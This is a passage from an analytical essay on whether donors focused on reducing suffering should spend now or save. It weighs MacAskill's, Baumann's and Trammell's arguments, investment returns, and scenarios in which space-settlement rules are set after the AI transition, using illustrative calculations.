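|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10^24 people to come | 10^−18 | about 10^17 |
| Uniform, 10^14 people to come | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
| Ord's prior, counted in centuries | 1 in 4,000 | 440 |
| Ord's prior, counted in lives | 1 in 40 | 4.3 |

The rows concern slightly different claims, some about a person's rank and others about a decisive event. Even so, the choice of prior changes the answer by far more than any evidence about AI or weapons could, and no one has found a neutral way to choose one. The base-rate argument is a good reason to distrust a confident belief that the present is the hinge of history, but it depends too heavily on the choice of prior to justify near-certainty that the belief is false.

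### The inductive argument

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a particular prior, is that influence has risen over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so future people should be more influential than people today.

MacAskill's main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. He knew nothing of most threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. He also thought slavery and torture were proper. MacAskill argues that he would have done better to pass his money to the present than to spend it on what he thought was good. The case is weaker over shorter periods, but MacAskill thinks it still holds. In 1970 nobody had described nuclear winter, there was little anyone could do about dangerous AI, and population ethics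 was not yet a serious field. Even opportunities to help one's contemporaries have improved since 1920, when there were no cheap life-saving medicines for the poorest people.

MacAskill's argument does not require waiting forever. He expects the growth of knowledge to slow at some point, and each generation that waits leaves a little less future to influence.

Mogensen notices that the two arguments conflict. If influence has always risen, people now are more influential than any of the roughly 100 billion who came before them, and that claim also has a very low prior under the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill accepts it based on informal historical comparisons. If those can overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000, it is harder to dismiss informal arguments about the present century on principle.

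The definition of influence also leaves it unclear whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that the probabilities are those of the person deciding now. By that standard, ignorance in 1600 did not reduce the good that people could have done, only their chance of finding it. Mogensen suggests asking what a past person would have chosen if she had tried to do the most good given her own beliefs, and then judging that choice by present beliefs. For example, an altruist who believed that witches raised storms might have paid to have them hunted. On this definition, ignorance does reduce the influence of people in 1600, as MacAskill's comparison requires.

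He finds the line between direct spending and investment harder to draw. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but treats shaping the values of an age, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible source of direct influence in 1600. The reason for treating these differently is unclear. Defining investment as anything that aims at a distant benefit would not help, because for a longtermist that covers nearly all worthwhile spending. This matters in practice for suffering reducers, because much of their work both spreads concern about suffering and recruits people who share it.

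Mogensen's most useful objection is that a rising trend in the value of spending does not by itself favour saving, because the value of investing may have risen as well. If the two had always been equal, we would conclude from history that saving is no better than spending. By the break-even rule, saving and spending do equal good when (1+r)(1−h)(1+g) = 1, where r is the yearly return, h is the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose, and g is the yearly growth in influence. With a 5% return and a 6% chance of loss, that holds if influence grows by about 1.3% a year. If the chance of loss is 2%, saving is better at any positive rate of growth. So the inductive argument is incomplete without evidence on how often long-lived funds fail, which Franklin's trusts can supply.

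### What is unusual about this century

MacAskill grants that the present differs from most of a long future in ways that could make it influential. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach all of them. Any sum is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. People can also communicate almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

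He considers this a major reason to move away from the low prior, but thinks people overrate it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but the risk of extinction from them is already tiny. It would offer much less protection against a hostile superintelligence. Humanity may also stay on Earth, or within the solar system, for many thousands of years, and people throughout that time would have the same advantage.

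MacAskill thinks the strongest reason to believe the present is unusually influential is the speed of economic and technological change. Even 2% annual growth could not last 10,000 years, because the economy would then have to be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and while it lasts, humanity goes through possible inventions unusually quickly and is more likely to reach a decisive one. But rapid change also makes long-term plans unreliable, which removes an advantage that patient altruists would have in a stable world. The period of fast growth also spans centuries, so it gives no special reason to pick the present decades. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that people alive today are probably not among them.

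### Only the times that savings can reach

Greg Lewis, another participant in the 2019 discussion, argued that a donor need not compare the present with the whole future. If money cannot last a million years, it makes no difference how influential people will be then. MacAskill accepts the point and restricts the hinge claim to the next 1,000 years, but still finds it unlikely. He adds that even a small chance of preserving wealth for longer could matter, because it might grow so large.

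Restricting the comparison to the next 1,000 years greatly raises this century's chance of being the most influential. A uniform prior over those ten centuries gives it a 10% chance, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 50%. Ordinary arguments could be that strong. If the evidence showed only that the most influential century is one of the first three, this one would still have a one-in-three chance.

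Living at the most influential time is neither necessary nor sufficient for spending now to be the right choice. In the earlier 30-year example with a 5% return, a donor who faces a 2% yearly chance of loss should wait even if today is twice as influential as the later date. A donor who faces a 6% chance might be right to spend now even if the later date were somewhat more influential.

The risk of loss matters even more over longer periods. MacAskill notes that money invested at 5% for 200 years grows 17,000-fold. A 2% yearly chance of losing the money reduces the expected growth to about 300-fold, and a 6% chance leaves an expected 7 cents for every dollar invested. The presumption in favour of saving for very long periods depends on keeping that risk low for two centuries.

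The donor's decision also depends on the chance that lock-in or extinction comes before the money is spent. MacAskill excludes this chance from his definition of influence because he uses a model by the economist Philip Trammell that counts it separately, as a discount rate. If each year brings a 3% chance of an event after which money can do nothing, the opportunity to do good has about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. If influence otherwise stays constant, a fund with a 5% annual return and a 2% annual chance of loss would then do 0.95 times as much good after 30 years as spending the money immediately. Spending now is therefore slightly better in this example, even though the present is not the hinge of history.

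### A change of mind

MacAskill has since changed his view of the present's importance considerably. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had informally compared two kinds of reasoning for several years. One extrapolates from broad historical patterns and suggests that the present is unlikely to be special, while the other works from the mechanisms behind a particular change. He judged that people who used the second kind had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and progress in AI. He also called the next five to ten years a special time because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views.

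This addresses the worry that the hinge claim is fishy, since a good record on related questions makes an error less likely. But the record is informal and covers only a handful of cases that he chose himself. A few successes cannot show an error rate below one in eleven million, though they can matter a good deal to someone who starts from a prior like Ord's.

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. About two-thirds of the variance would then remain in 2100. But a third is far more than one would expect from an ordinary century, given that there may be millions of centuries.

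His practical advice has changed much less. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research group where he works, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money for the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They think donors could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it first. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, a draft of his suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30–50%, partly because it expects other philanthropic money to grow even faster than investments in AI. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better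 Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill discusses how to spend during the intelligence explosion and after it.

So he still recommends saving, except for work that cannot wait, but for a peak that may be years away instead of centuries. He told 80,000 Hours that people could leave many problems, but not all, to a later, well-behaved superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a section on challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early.

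### When the good is suffering prevented

The base-rate argument relies on counting people and does not depend on anyone's values, so a suffering reducer starts with the same prior as everyone else. The replies to it apply less well to her. Mogensen's higher prior comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. Those futures contain little of the suffering that s-risks involve, unless whatever replaces humanity spreads through space. A suffering reducer cares mostly about the large futures, and in those the uniform prior is as low as before. The time of perils also gives her less reason to hurry, since many of its dangers would end civilisation without causing an s-risk. Most of her case for urgency therefore has to come from lock-in.

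Some routes to lock-in bear closely on suffering. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, lists the widespread design of new beings and the settlement of space among the developments that could have very lasting effects. The design of new beings could determine whether digital minds suffer, and space settlement could determine how far any suffering spreads. Both are also reasons to think that suffering reducers have unusual influence while life is confined to one planet, although the important decisions about space may come after the AI transition.

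The inductive argument changes more when the goal is to reduce suffering. MacAskill considers moral progress the most important reason why influence has grown, but someone trying to reduce suffering can count on that progress only if her successors give suffering as much weight as she does. Baumann also argues that influence depends on one's values. Growth in factual knowledge is more dependable, but when a harm starts small, that knowledge tends to arrive late. Someone in 1970 who had foreseen the growth of factory farming could have opposed it while the industry was smaller and probably easier to change. Hardly anyone foresaw it, so on MacAskill's definition even 1970 may not have been a very influential time. For harms of this sort, influence should peak between the first clear warning and the time the practice becomes entrenched, and it may fall afterwards even as knowledge keeps growing.

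MacAskill estimates that a third of the variance in the value of the future, judged by his own values, will disappear this century. The figure for suffering could be higher if the main danger is conflict between AI systems, because the AI transition may settle most of the uncertainty. It could be lower if the main danger is wild animals suffering on other planets, since much could still be undecided in 2100.

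## Baumann's 2020 case for saving first

MacAskill judged the influence of different times by his own values. In *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, Baumann (2020) argued that the best time to act depends on what a donor wants to prevent, and comes later for suffering reducers than for most other longtermists. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, and his essay is the most direct statement of the patient view for people who aim to reduce suffering.

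Baumann argues that people can usually do more about a danger in the years or decades before it arrives than long in advance, when they can hardly tell how it will arise. Most s-risks require mature technology, such as AI that transforms the economy, while a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic requires much less. A donor who fears that one of these could soon end humanity therefore has a reason to spend now, whereas a suffering reducer can build up money and knowledge until the danger is nearer and easier to understand. Baumann grants that early work may have special value because it builds a field.

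The weak point is that people can settle an outcome long before the harm begins. If animals start to suffer on distant planets in 2500 under rules that governments adopt in 2050, a suffering reducer would have the most influence around 2050. Baumann accepted that a political or social change in the coming decades could lock in a later s-risk, but he gave this little weight because he could not identify a clear pathway or a promising way to influence one. His candidates included reducing malevolence, widening the circle of beings that people care about, and improving political systems. His low estimate of present influence therefore comes partly from not knowing what to do, and research may fix that faster than waiting.

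### How much a risky return is worth

When Baumann wrote, safe investments arguably paid less than inflation, so a patient donor had to buy risky assets such as shares. The average return on these assets overstates their value to a donor whose first dollars do more good than her last. Baumann therefore uses the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the donor would find as good as the risky one.

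Suppose a fund has an even chance of doubling or halving, for an average gain of 25%. If the good it does rises with the square root of the money, the gamble is worth as much as a certain gain of 12.5%. If the good rises with the logarithm, so that every doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, the gamble is worth no more than leaving the money alone.

Baumann assumes lognormal returns, which means that the logarithm of a year's growth factor follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

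certainty equivalent = exp(μ + (1−γ)σ²/2) − 1.

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 0, every dollar does the same amount of good, and the formula gives the ordinary expected return. The square-root case is γ = 0.5 and the logarithmic case is γ = 1.

In Baumann's first example, the donor borrows enough to hold twice her own wealth in shares, with μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.4. The expected return is exp(0.10) − 1, or 10.5% a year. With γ = 0.5, the certainty equivalent is exp(0.06) − 1, or about 6.2%, though Baumann gives 6.1%. In the second example, she invests without borrowing, with μ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2. The expected return is 5.1%, and the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is 3.0%.

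These examples change the borrowing and the attitude to risk at the same time. Separating the two shows how much depends on γ.

| How the good done rises with money | Certainty equivalent without borrowing | Certainty equivalent with twofold leverage |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (γ = 0) | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| With the square root (γ = 0.5) | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| With the logarithm (γ = 1) | 3.0% | 2.0% |
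| More slowly still (γ = 2) | 1.0% | −5.8% |

Borrowing helps only if γ is below about 0.83, and nobody has measured γ for work on s-risks. Donors should pick a lower value if they think the field could usefully employ hundreds of researchers rather than a handful.

All these returns are before inflation. With prices rising 2% a year, Baumann's two certainty equivalents fall to about 4% and 1%. He adds that the right comparison depends on what the donor will buy. The cost of helping wild animals may rise only with inflation, whereas a donor who gives cash to people needs returns above economic growth. Spending on s-risk research goes largely to salaries, which tend to rise with economic growth, so the unleveraged return would barely keep up with them.

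Baumann concludes that the leveraged return still comfortably exceeds economic growth plus the philanthropic discount rate. That rate is the yearly allowance for dangers such as extinction, expropriation and value drift. His conclusion is too favorable to saving if one fund supplies most of a cause's money. In the square-root case, a fund that grows by 4% a year after inflation can do only 2% more good for each year it waits, and a 2% yearly chance of losing the whole fund would cancel that gain.

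### Does patience earn a premium?

A common argument for waiting is that most people want to consume soon and will pay patient lenders for the use of their money. Baumann found this hard to reconcile with the low interest rates of 2020. He suspected that many wealthy people save because there is little else they want to do with their money, and he noted that central banks also influence rates.

Planning for centuries gives an investor little advantage either. Someone with a 200-year plan holds shares and bonds through ten periods of 20 years, and in each period she competes with ordinary savers who are patient enough to wait 20 years. Their saving is enough to push the return down. Baumann thinks altruists may instead have an advantage in tolerating risk. He suggests that if they could collect the return on shares without a delay, they might well take it and spend it now.

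Very long leases are a possible exception. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Philip Trammell said that a 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright. Ownership after the first century therefore costs only about 10% of the full price, which is a bargain for someone who cares equally about every century. These prices imply that buyers discount future rents about 2.3% a year faster than the rents grow. Trammell doubts that land is the best long-term investment, but the example illustrates a market with few patient buyers.

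Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable donors, replied on the day Baumann's essay appeared that rates might rise again, in which case the long-run average could still be high enough to justify waiting. Another comment mentioned an Austrian 100-year bond that paid 0.88%. A donor who bought that bond would not have gained from a recovery in rates. If yields on such bonds rose to 3%, its price would fall by about two-thirds.

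Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, treats value drift as a large part of the case for spending sooner. He has also argued that a low discount rate is no reason for a donor to hold different investments. He starts from a 1969 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the best portfolio depends on the assets' expected returns, how their prices move together, and the investor's aversion to risk. The discount rate determines how fast she should spend but doesn't affect which assets she should own.

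Real share prices depart from Merton's assumptions because they tend to recover a little after long falls. Dickens tested this on American data from 1872 to 2015. An investor who did not discount the future at all should have held at most 178% of her wealth in shares, against 174% for one with a 3% discount rate, a difference too small to matter. A patient donor can also lock money away in private companies, but studies have found that private equity returned no more than small, cheap public companies bought partly with borrowed money. Dickens's results support Baumann's doubt, because they leave no obvious asset that earns a donor more simply for being patient.

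Yarrow Bouchard raises a different difficulty in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025). Bouchard imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people, who put it in a global share fund and earn 7% a year. The donor could do no better by holding the same fund for them, and if the recipients would rather spend the money, they presumably value early help more. This objection has force for cash gifts but does not apply to s-risks, because most of the beings who would suffer do not exist yet and cannot choose when to receive help.

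### Patient and impatient funders of one cause

Other donors' behaviour can still make patience worthwhile. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who all want the same public good, such as research that benefits everyone who cares about the subject, whoever pays for it. Each has a fixed budget and decides how much to spend or invest at each moment. At any moment, each additional unit of spending does less good than the last. The funders differ only in how much they discount the future.

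An impatient funder spends heavily at the start. Extra spending then adds little, while later years will probably be short of money. The patient funder therefore invests everything and starts spending when the impatient funder has run out. The impatient funder can exploit this by spending even faster, knowing that the patient funder will pay for the later years. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. In an earlier version, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), a patient funder who is rich enough can respond by subsidising the impatient funder's future spending.

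A patient funder gains more from following its own schedule, instead of spending like the others, when its share of the money is smaller. The gain grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so a patient funder with a small enough share would give up nearly its whole budget to be able to spend the rest on its own schedule.

The model has a simple solution when impact is logarithmic and both funders fix their schedules at the start. Let a be the impatient funder's yearly discount rate, b the patient funder's rate, and k the impatient funder's budget divided by the patient one's. The patient funder begins to spend after

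T = ln(1 + k × a/b) / a

years. With equal budgets, a = 4% and b = 0.5%, T is 55 years. This is close to Trammell's own guess of about fifty, which he gave to readers of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, a forum page about the interview. If the aim is to raise human consumption in general, he guessed that a fund would have to wait perhaps a thousand years, until it held a large part of the world's wealth. He added that it would probably never get that far, even though the policy does the most good in expectation.

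A yearly risk that ends everyone's chance to do good raises both discount rates and shortens the wait considerably.

| Shared yearly risk | Wait with equal budgets | Wait if the patient funder has 1% of the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 years | 167 years |
| 3% | 16 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 35 years |

In the last case, a fund with 1% of the money would have only about a 3% chance of ever spending anything. Few trustees would follow such a plan, even if its expected value were high.

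The model fits suffering reducers poorly in one respect, because it recommends saving everything only when somebody else is paying for present work. Hardly anyone else funds research on s-risks. If the patient donors all withdrew, present spending would fall to almost nothing, and the first dollar spent would then do a great deal of good. Trammell gave Wiblin and colleagues a rule of thumb that better fits a cause with no other funder. If impact is logarithmic and the present is a typical time, patient donors should together spend a share of their assets each year equal to their discount rate, so a 1% discount rate means spending 1% a year. The return on investment doesn't affect this share. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also leaves more money for later years, which reduces the need to save, and the two effects cancel. Cook and Corlouer work out how the best spending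 rate changes when AI may arrive soon.

The model better fits work that both suffering reducers and others want done. Governments, companies and large foundations pay for general research on AI safety, some of which also makes conflict between AI systems less likely. A small patient donor can leave that work to them and keep her money for problems they ignore.

### Why the first money may do the most

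Baumann thinks the neglect of s-risk work is perhaps the strongest argument against his own view. The work receives very little money, and he thinks it may never be so neglected again, especially if efforts to build the movement succeed. With diminishing returns, a dollar given now could do more than one given after the field has grown.

How much a donor can achieve by waiting depends on how fast her fund grows compared with the field's spending. Suppose impact is logarithmic and the field's yearly spending grows by 10% a year after inflation. In 20 years the field will spend 6.7 times as much, so an extra dollar will do 15% of the good it does now. A fund that earns 5% a year will have grown to 2.65 times its original size, so the donor will achieve only 39% of what she could have achieved at the start. If the field's spending stays the same, she will achieve 2.65 times as much. Waiting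 breaks even when the field's spending grows as fast as the fund.

A patient strategy includes both saving money and recruiting donors, but success in recruiting makes the savings less necessary. Trammell answered in the interview that the savings matter mostly in the futures where recruitment fails. If there is a two-thirds chance that new donors make a fund worthless, its expected value falls to a third of what it would otherwise be, and he thinks the other considerations are large enough to outweigh this. That may be true over a century of compound returns. Over ten years at 5%, however, a fund grows by only 63%, which would not offset the loss of two-thirds of its expected value.

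The neglect of s-risks is a weaker reason to spend now if there is nothing good to fund. Baumann mentions the complaint that research on priorities has failed to find any clearly effective way to reduce s-risks. He concludes that suffering reducers should both save money and invest in research and building a movement. According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering could keep its key staff with $100,000. With $200,000, it could pay for the equivalent of three full-time people, expand its fellowship for newcomers and do more outreach in person. If a donor saves the first $100,000 instead, the people who could have advised her on how to use it may have left by the time she is ready to spend it.

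Baumann also asks whether the fund would do well in the futures where money matters most. Suppose a fund is equally likely to quadruple or to halve, and that a dollar does 1 unit of good in one of those futures and 3 in the other. If the fund quadruples in the future where a dollar does less good, each dollar saved does an average of 0.5 × (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 2.75 units of good. If it quadruples in the future where a dollar does more, the average is 0.5 × (4 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 6.25. A world war would probably resemble the first case, since share prices would fall and states might seize private wealth. Rapid growth driven by AI might resemble the second. Baumann leaves open which effect is larger.

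### The case in late 2026

Interest rates are well above their 2020 level, as Dickens thought they might be, and this affects Baumann's two examples differently. Higher rates help a cautious donor, because a safe return of 2% after inflation would multiply a fund by 1.8 over 30 years and would beat the 1% that unleveraged shares were worth to Baumann's donor with logarithmic utility.

Baumann's leveraged example depends on the donor being able to borrow at zero interest. If loans cost 4% and the expected return on shares stays where Baumann put it, the certainty equivalent falls from 6.2% to 2.0% before inflation. By Merton's formula, even this risk-tolerant donor should then hold only half her wealth in shares. But Baumann notes that, in theory, the expected return on shares is the safe rate plus a risk premium. If that return has also risen by four points, both of his portfolios gain about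 four points, though inflation may offset some of the gain. The result therefore depends on the current size of the premium, which nobody can observe directly.

Trammell wrote that interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk, to compensate savers for the chance that they will never use the money. He granted that the assumptions behind this may fail, and they seem especially likely to fail for s-risks. Investors have less reason to save if they expect to die in a catastrophe, but not if they expect to prosper while digital minds or animals suffer. In that case, interest rates would not compensate a suffering reducer for the risk she cares about.

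The timing premise has held up less well than the financial one. Baumann treated the early arrival of transformative AI as an exception, in which suffering reducers would have a unique opportunity and investing would arguably make little sense. Ord's current forecasts make that exception one of the main cases to plan for. Early arrival weakens the case for saving first most when the s-risk is conflict between AI systems, because the technology that could kill everyone could also cause the s-risk, and the two dangers would arrive together. The claim that s-risks come later could still be right for suffering on other planets. The case for saving also depends on whether savings will buy any influence after the AI transition.

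The neglect of work on suffering risks is as strong a reason to spend now as it was in 2020. A single rich donor could provide all the funding that the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk sought for 2026, so nobody needs to save for decades to become an important funder of this work.

Baumann does not appear to have published a revision of the essay. In *New book on s-risks* (2022), he introduced a book-length guide that discusses moral advocacy, political interventions and the role of emerging technologies. These overlap with the candidates he listed in 2020, when he found no clear pathway for any of them. A donor who finds his later account convincing has more to fund than the essay suggested.

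The non-financial half of Baumann's advice depends less on a long wait. Dupuis (2026), in *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, plans for about 100 million seconds, or a little over three years, before AI changes everything, and writes for people who prioritize ending extreme suffering. Even on that schedule, Dupuis recommends capacity building when the future is too confusing to predict. This means recruiting people who care about the suffering of all beings, especially in governments and AI laboratories, and working out which projects would help. Dupuis thinks the greatest obstacle to influencing the world after the transition is knowing whether an action would make things better or worse. Three years of investment at 5% would add only 16% to a donor's money, and wouldn't help remove that obstacle unless someone funded the research in the meantime.

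## Space settlement as a decision that may come after the AI transition

Baumann's claim that s-risks come later than other dangers is most plausible for suffering on other planets. Who settles space, and under what rules, may stay undecided until after the AI transition. If so, that decision could affect suffering more than the transition itself, and a group that still had money and a clear aim could then achieve more with them than it can now.

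### How settlement could multiply suffering

Space could hold an enormous number of minds. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry across the Solar System could use roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can copy themselves quickly, need less energy and can travel between stars far more easily than people. If he is right, the rules for treating digital beings would apply to most of the beings who ever live.

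Distance makes any such rules hard to enforce. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares a government that spans star systems to police who take three weeks to answer a call about a robbery. The delay between galaxies would be millions of years. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor add in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, settlers would have little reason to fear conquest, but nobody could stop a settlement from torturing its own inhabitants.

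Delaney and Taylor think that some settlements are bound to go badly wrong as their cultures drift apart. If each of the hundred billion star systems in this galaxy had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing extreme suffering, about a hundred would do so on average. That is a tiny share of the galaxy, and someone who weighs happiness against suffering might accept it. A suffering reducer would not, because a hundred star systems could contain far more suffering than Earth ever has.

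Settlers may also come into conflict. A race to claim stars would favour groups that care only about acquiring resources, which would have no reason to protect the minds that work for them. If conquest is difficult, a settlement that wants something from another may use threats instead, perhaps threatening to harm minds it has created for that purpose.

Transplanted wildlife is a smaller worry if DiGiovanni is right that few people have a strong incentive to seed other planets with life. It may also be the easiest worry to deal with. People give up little by agreeing to ban something that few of them want to do, so a small group might well win a ban in a negotiation, provided it takes part.

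Suffering reducers have little hope of preventing space settlement altogether. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* weighs the s-risks of settlement against its role in protecting humanity from extinction, and many longtermists care a great deal about that protection. Changing the rules for settlement is a more realistic aim.

### When people might decide

Large-scale settlement probably has to wait for AI that can run mines and factories in space, but after that it could come quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each reachable galaxy, at 99% of the speed of light would use less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Building the industry to capture that energy is the difficult part. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that work on the first Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors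 around the Sun, will begin in 10 to 35 years.

MacAskill thinks governments regard very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely, and so do not seriously discuss how to govern it. He expects perhaps a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

Some of the rules may come much sooner. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had by then stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also expected governments to decide soon who may mine asteroids, which could set a precedent for claims on other stars. So settlement involves a series of decisions. Precedents may come before the AI transition, claims on the Solar System during it or soon after, and interstellar probes later still.

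### Why influence might peak after the transition

If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first could keep them indefinitely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several ways to allocate them. A finders-keepers rule would favour the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction would favour the richest. A more principled procedure could still go wrong if its principles were mistaken. In each case, the lock-in happens when people allocate the stars, after the AI transition.

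Baumann (2019), in *Thoughts on longtermism*, gives a reason to think that each agent's influence falls once space settlement is under way. A larger future contains more beings who suffer, but also more agents who try to shape it, so each agent has a smaller share of the influence. He found it plausible that people today have unusual influence because they live in a population bottleneck, a time when the population is small compared with what may follow. This is a reason to act before humanity expands, but not a reason to act this decade, because the bottleneck lasts until settlers and their copies spread.

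Suffering reducers would also know far more by then. They could see who had power and which threats settlers were making, and they might know which digital minds can suffer. They would have much better advice, too. MacAskill suggests that donors could pay AI systems to do strategy research shortly before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, arrives. This research would be better and much cheaper than human research. For such a small field, this could matter more than any return on investment.

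MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. Searching for drug candidates by hand today, for example, will matter little once AI can do it. Detailed rules for interstellar settlements might also be worth delaying, since nobody yet knows what settlers will be able to do.

Delaney and Taylor's proposal is one example of how rules could be made close to the event. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with enough power to overrule everyone in the new colony. It would enforce a short code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering, and put a copy of itself on every probe the colony sent out. Delaney and Taylor would delay departures until people had reflected on the code, and ideally until technology was nearly mature and the dangers were better understood. They admit that this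 would itself be a lock-in, and they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only the narrow code.

Delaney and Taylor suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, since a disaster that destroyed one galaxy could then no longer spread. But most lives may come after that point, and they acknowledge that nothing would then prevent s-risks. A suffering reducer who joined that negotiation late, with money and good advisers, could still press for the nightwatchmen to stay on.

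### Why it might peak earlier

The outcome of the later negotiation may already be decided before it begins. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent, and MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets out the steps. The power trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of an automated police force and army. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As newer systems take over tasks and learn, the power reloads the original AGI to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. If such a power wrote its constitution before settlement began, its settlers would take it with them.

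Temporary control could become permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for only ten years, but use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A conference in 2060 might then officially decide how to divide the stars, but people who had gained their positions in 2035 would control the result.

Minorities may lose their bargaining power during the same period. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals have a reason to share power only while they do not know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies today, but they will lose most of this influence when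 AI does their research.

Suffering reducers would then lack the leverage that the British abolitionists had over mainstream politicians. A ruler whose workers, soldiers and advisers are all machines needs nobody's support, so even a rich and well-informed group might have nothing to offer. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, and a sadistic dictator is an s-risk in itself. Commitments between AI systems could end the chance to bargain even sooner.

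Space alone probably won't give one country that much control. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse give about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that others can still recover from, and about a 5% chance that it makes a decisive advantage possible. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter of 10 November 2026 introduces a discussion of how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and why this could shape a bargain with China even without a space race. Both fit a future in which the leading power has much more bargaining power but still has to negotiate.

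### Three scenarios

The value of saving depends on how much the transition leaves undecided.

In an early lock-in, one state, company or coalition gains control during the transition and sets the terms for space. By then, nobody needs the money a saver has kept. A spender may already have secured a treaty clause, or a rule against cruelty in an AI company's instructions to its models, but this only helps if the winner keeps to it.

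In a long open period, several powers survive and agree to delay launching their probes for decades. The saver can then use everything she has learned, while most of the spender's early research is out of date. Some of the spender's work may still matter, especially if it helped bring about the agreement to wait.

The third possibility is partial lock-in followed by bargaining. The transition settles which parties can negotiate and perhaps a few basic principles, and those parties then negotiate the rest. MacAskill thinks two powers could even have their machines enforce a treaty indefinitely. A saver can pay for research and advocacy during the bargaining if at least one party listens to outsiders. A spender may have helped people who care about suffering join one of the parties before the transition settled who could negotiate.

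Illustrative numbers can help show which assumptions matter most. Suppose a dollar spent now does one unit of good if early lock-in follows. A dollar saved for 20 years at 5%, with a 2% chance of loss each year, grows to $1.77 in expectation. Assume each of those later dollars does 2 units of good in a long open period, because people know much more by then, but 0.6 units in the bargaining scenario.

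| Scenario | Probability | Good done by a dollar spent now | Good done by a dollar saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early lock-in | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Long open period | 20% | 0.2 | 3.54 |
| Partial lock-in, then bargaining | 40% | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| Weighted average | | 0.76 | 1.13 |

Saving does about 50% more good in this example. More than 60% of the saver's total comes from the long open period, even though it is the least likely scenario. If the chance of bargaining stays at 40%, saving is better when the chance of a long open period is above about 11%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

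| Changed assumption | Spend now | Save |
|---|---|---|
| Long open period has a 5% chance, early lock-in 55% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Each later dollar does 1 unit in the open period instead of 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| The saver has no influence in the bargaining | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Spending now does only a quarter as much good in an early lock-in | 0.46 | 1.13 |

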